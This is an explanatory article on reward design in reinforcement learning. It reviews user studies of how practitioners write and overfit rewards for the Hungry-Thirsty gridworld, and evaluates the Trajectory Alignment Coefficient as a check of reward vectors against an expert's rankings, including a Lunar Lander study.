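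Booth and colleagues call this approach myopic, because it considers one step at a time while the agent maximises the sum over all steps. The vector [−0.1, 0.05, 0, 1] puts the four conditions in the same order as P25 and makes shuttling optimal at both distances, so the ranking itself is not at fault. At nine moves, the vector's two sides are 2.81 and 0.53. The ranking leaves out how many steps the agent will spend in each condition. With P25's other three numbers unchanged, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty would have to be below −0.32 to make trips to food nine moves away worthwhile.

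Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would be in each condition. P5 noticed that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would punish the agent on its way back to the water. The term 11(1 − x)a in the inequality represents this penalty. P23 identified the main danger, which is that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to stay at the water and collect that reward instead of looking for food. P23 added that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes this worse, but nevertheless submitted a reward vector with both features.

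Even participants who understand the problem can get the numbers wrong, because the largest safe reward depends on distances and probabilities that are hard to work out mentally. Booth and colleagues cite 2015 work by Knox and Stone in which non-experts also gave a learning agent feedback on its immediate behaviour, with little regard for how the rewards would add up.

The written reward is still useful evidence of what its author wants. Booth and colleagues see their findings as support for inverse reward design, a method that treats a reward as a clue to the designer's intentions in the situations they had in mind. For example, P23's vector produces the right behaviour when the food is close, so an agent could infer that P23 wants it to eat, but be more cautious about relying on the vector in other layouts.

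### How many participants overfitted?

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the user study. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, a reward the participant had tried and rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 sated steps over 5,000 runs. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the near layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

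One expert, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 28 sated steps per run with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2. Both vectors make shuttling between food and water optimal at distances of three and nine moves. The submitted vector is 100 times [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], and rewards that large may well disrupt a neural network's learning.

The 68% figure is weaker evidence than the computer experiments. By the formal definition, an overfit reward must do better than the alternative in the context where the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues discarded the participants' own algorithms and settings, so they can't tell overfitting from a failure to pick the best reward. The threshold is also only four sated steps per run. In Muslimani and colleagues' experiments, the scores of agents trained on a single reward often had a standard deviation of around 40 steps.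 If the neural networks vary as much, an average over ten agents could easily be off by a dozen steps. With about four rewards and three algorithms per participant, at least one rejected reward would often beat the chosen one by chance. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms first, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

### A score for agreement with an expert

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score that can warn a designer about a bad reward before any training. It requires an expert, who may know nothing about reinforcement learning, to say which of two runs is better, for a number of pairs. The reward also orders each pair, since one run has a higher return than the other. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two orderings agree. It is Kendall's τ_b again, this time comparing a reward with a person:

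(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the expert. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

The expert can also compare policies, which Muslimani and colleagues treat as probability distributions over runs. Suppose the food is nine moves away and an expert who cares only about sated steps compares three policies: shuttling, staying at the water, and never drinking. The expert ranks shuttling first and the other two equal, because an agent following either of them never eats. The table uses average reward per step in place of the return.

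| Reward vector | Shuttling | Staying at the water | Never drinking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] | 0.28 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.82 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] (P23) | 0.39 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] (P25) | −0.08 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |

P25's vector correctly ranks shuttling above never drinking but wrongly ranks staying at the water above shuttling, so P = Q = 1 and the score is 0. The second vector makes shuttling optimal, as the sparse reward does, but scores lower because it distinguishes between two policies that the expert considers equally bad. That distinction can matter during learning, and probably did for the agents that hardly ate under that vector.

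Shaping with a potential doesn't change the score if all the runs start in the same state, or with the same probabilities over starting states. It lowers every return by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, so the order stays the same. With different starting states, it can reverse the order. For example, if two runs have returns of 5 and 4 and their starting states have potentials of 2 and 0, the shaped returns are 3 and 4. Muslimani and colleagues prove that a common start is necessary as well as sufficient. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them also leaves the score unchanged.

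These proofs assume that runs never end. In Hungry-Thirsty, the potential left over when a run stops could change the order of two nearly equal runs.

### Choosing between two rewards

To test the score, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward vectors for the four-by-four board. They used the task metric as the "expert" to rank 12 runs from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high values of that metric. Participants could watch videos of these runs. Each participant made four choices with only the vectors, four with the score as well, and four with the score and a plot of how each reward ranked the runs.

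| Information given | Better reward chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, score and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

A reward counted as better if agents trained on it learned to eat more, averaged over three algorithms and a range of settings. Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, although three chose correctly every time. Participants also took about half as long with the score, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

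The choices covered a narrow range of mistakes. In all 12 pairs that Muslimani and colleagues list, the better vector has the smaller reward for being hungry but not thirsty. That reward is positive in the worse vector in 11 of the pairs, and it is never positive in the better one. A participant who always picked the vector with the smaller reward for that state would have been right every time without a score. The study therefore shows that the score helps people avoid one common and serious error, but not how well it would help with others.

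The 12 runs also came from a single layout, with food and water three moves apart and a fixed starting cell. Fixing the start keeps shaping from affecting the score, but rewards such as P23's fail only when the food is far away. Experts can't express a preference about long walks they never see, so a designer should also include runs from the difficult layouts.

In this grid, 12 runs were enough for a rough estimate of how the rewards rank. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards on small sets of runs and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from a set of 1,200 runs. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for sets of 12 runs, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100.

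### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the score on writing a reward, which is harder than choosing between two finished ones. They used a simulation called Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a craft between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight quantities, including distance from the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely.

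One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. After watching 15 of the pairs, eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights until they were satisfied. All could see the return their weights gave to each run. Six also saw the alignment score, updated after every change.

With the final rewards of these six, trained agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five. Average workload was 2.8 with the score and 4.1 without it. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so it saved little effort in that respect.

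The individual results show how much depends on a few people:

| | Alignment score of the final reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% |
| | 0.61 | 0% |
| | 0.24 | 0% |
| | 0.41 | 0% |
| | 0.64 | 99% |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% |
| | 0.62 | 100% |
| | 0.42 | 0% |
| | 0.73 | 17% |
| | 0.76 | 100% |
| | 0.81 | 99% |

The difference in landings has a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The score measures how closely a reward's ranking of runs matches the expert's, and it predicts success only loosely. One reward scored 0.68 and never led to a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and always did. The reward with a score of 0.73 and 17% success gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranked runs largely as the expert did, but it was so sparse that an agent would have had little to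 learn from until it landed safely by chance.

Because tuning by hand remained so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program find the weights. They replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth approximation, the average of

y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function responds to differences in return. A pair in the right order contributes up to 1 and a pair in the wrong order down to −1, and the program can follow the slope towards better weights. From the same 148 comparisons, it learned rewards that led to successful landings 70% of the time. The usual method of learning from preferences reached 50%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and Lunar Lander's standard reward reached 100%.

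### One reward for the task and another for learning

Booth and colleagues recommend specifying two rewards. One defines the problem and stays fixed. The other is a setting of the learner, like the learning rate, and the designer may tune it freely. Sorg makes essentially the same distinction between the designer reward and the agent reward. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox, one of Booth's co-authors, similarly recommends first writing a reward that reflects what people want, without any shaping, and then adding a separate shaping reward if necessary. In practice, designers rarely keep the two apart. Knox describes a review of papers on autonomous driving in which 13 of 19 used shaping. Of the eight that the reviewers could examine fully, none explained which rewards were shaping and which defined the task.

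Keeping the task reward separate from the learning reward makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, because each algorithm can learn from the reward that suits it while all are evaluated on the task reward. It also helps with debugging, because if the return including shaping rises during training while the task return falls, the shaping is encouraging the wrong behavior. The two rewards can also have different discount factors, so a designer can count every sated step equally in the task while the learner discounts later ones.

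But adding a second reward doesn't prevent mistakes in the learning reward, because the agent still maximises the learning reward. Participants in the user study effectively had two rewards, since the task metric was fixed and they wrote only the learning reward. The software plotted both totals, yet more than half of the participants submitted a reward that failed in some layout. Keeping the rewards separate would have protected them if they had derived their shaping from a potential, but the four numbers they could set don't allow that. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people write correct rewards by giving them more structure, though they didn't test this.

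It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond Hungry-Thirsty. Booth and colleagues point out that they studied a single domain and could check people's rewards only because they knew the true task metric. The 2025 study of the alignment score used the same metric in place of a human expert, so its rankings were perfectly consistent, whereas a real expert's would not be. A designer who can write the metric down can also use it as the reward, perhaps with a constant subtracted. In a grid of 64 states, they can also run the validity test on all twelve layouts before submitting anything. The alignment score is more useful in tasks like Lunar Lander, where an expert can recognise a good landing but may not be able to define one. The evidence for that task so far comes from 11 people and one expert.
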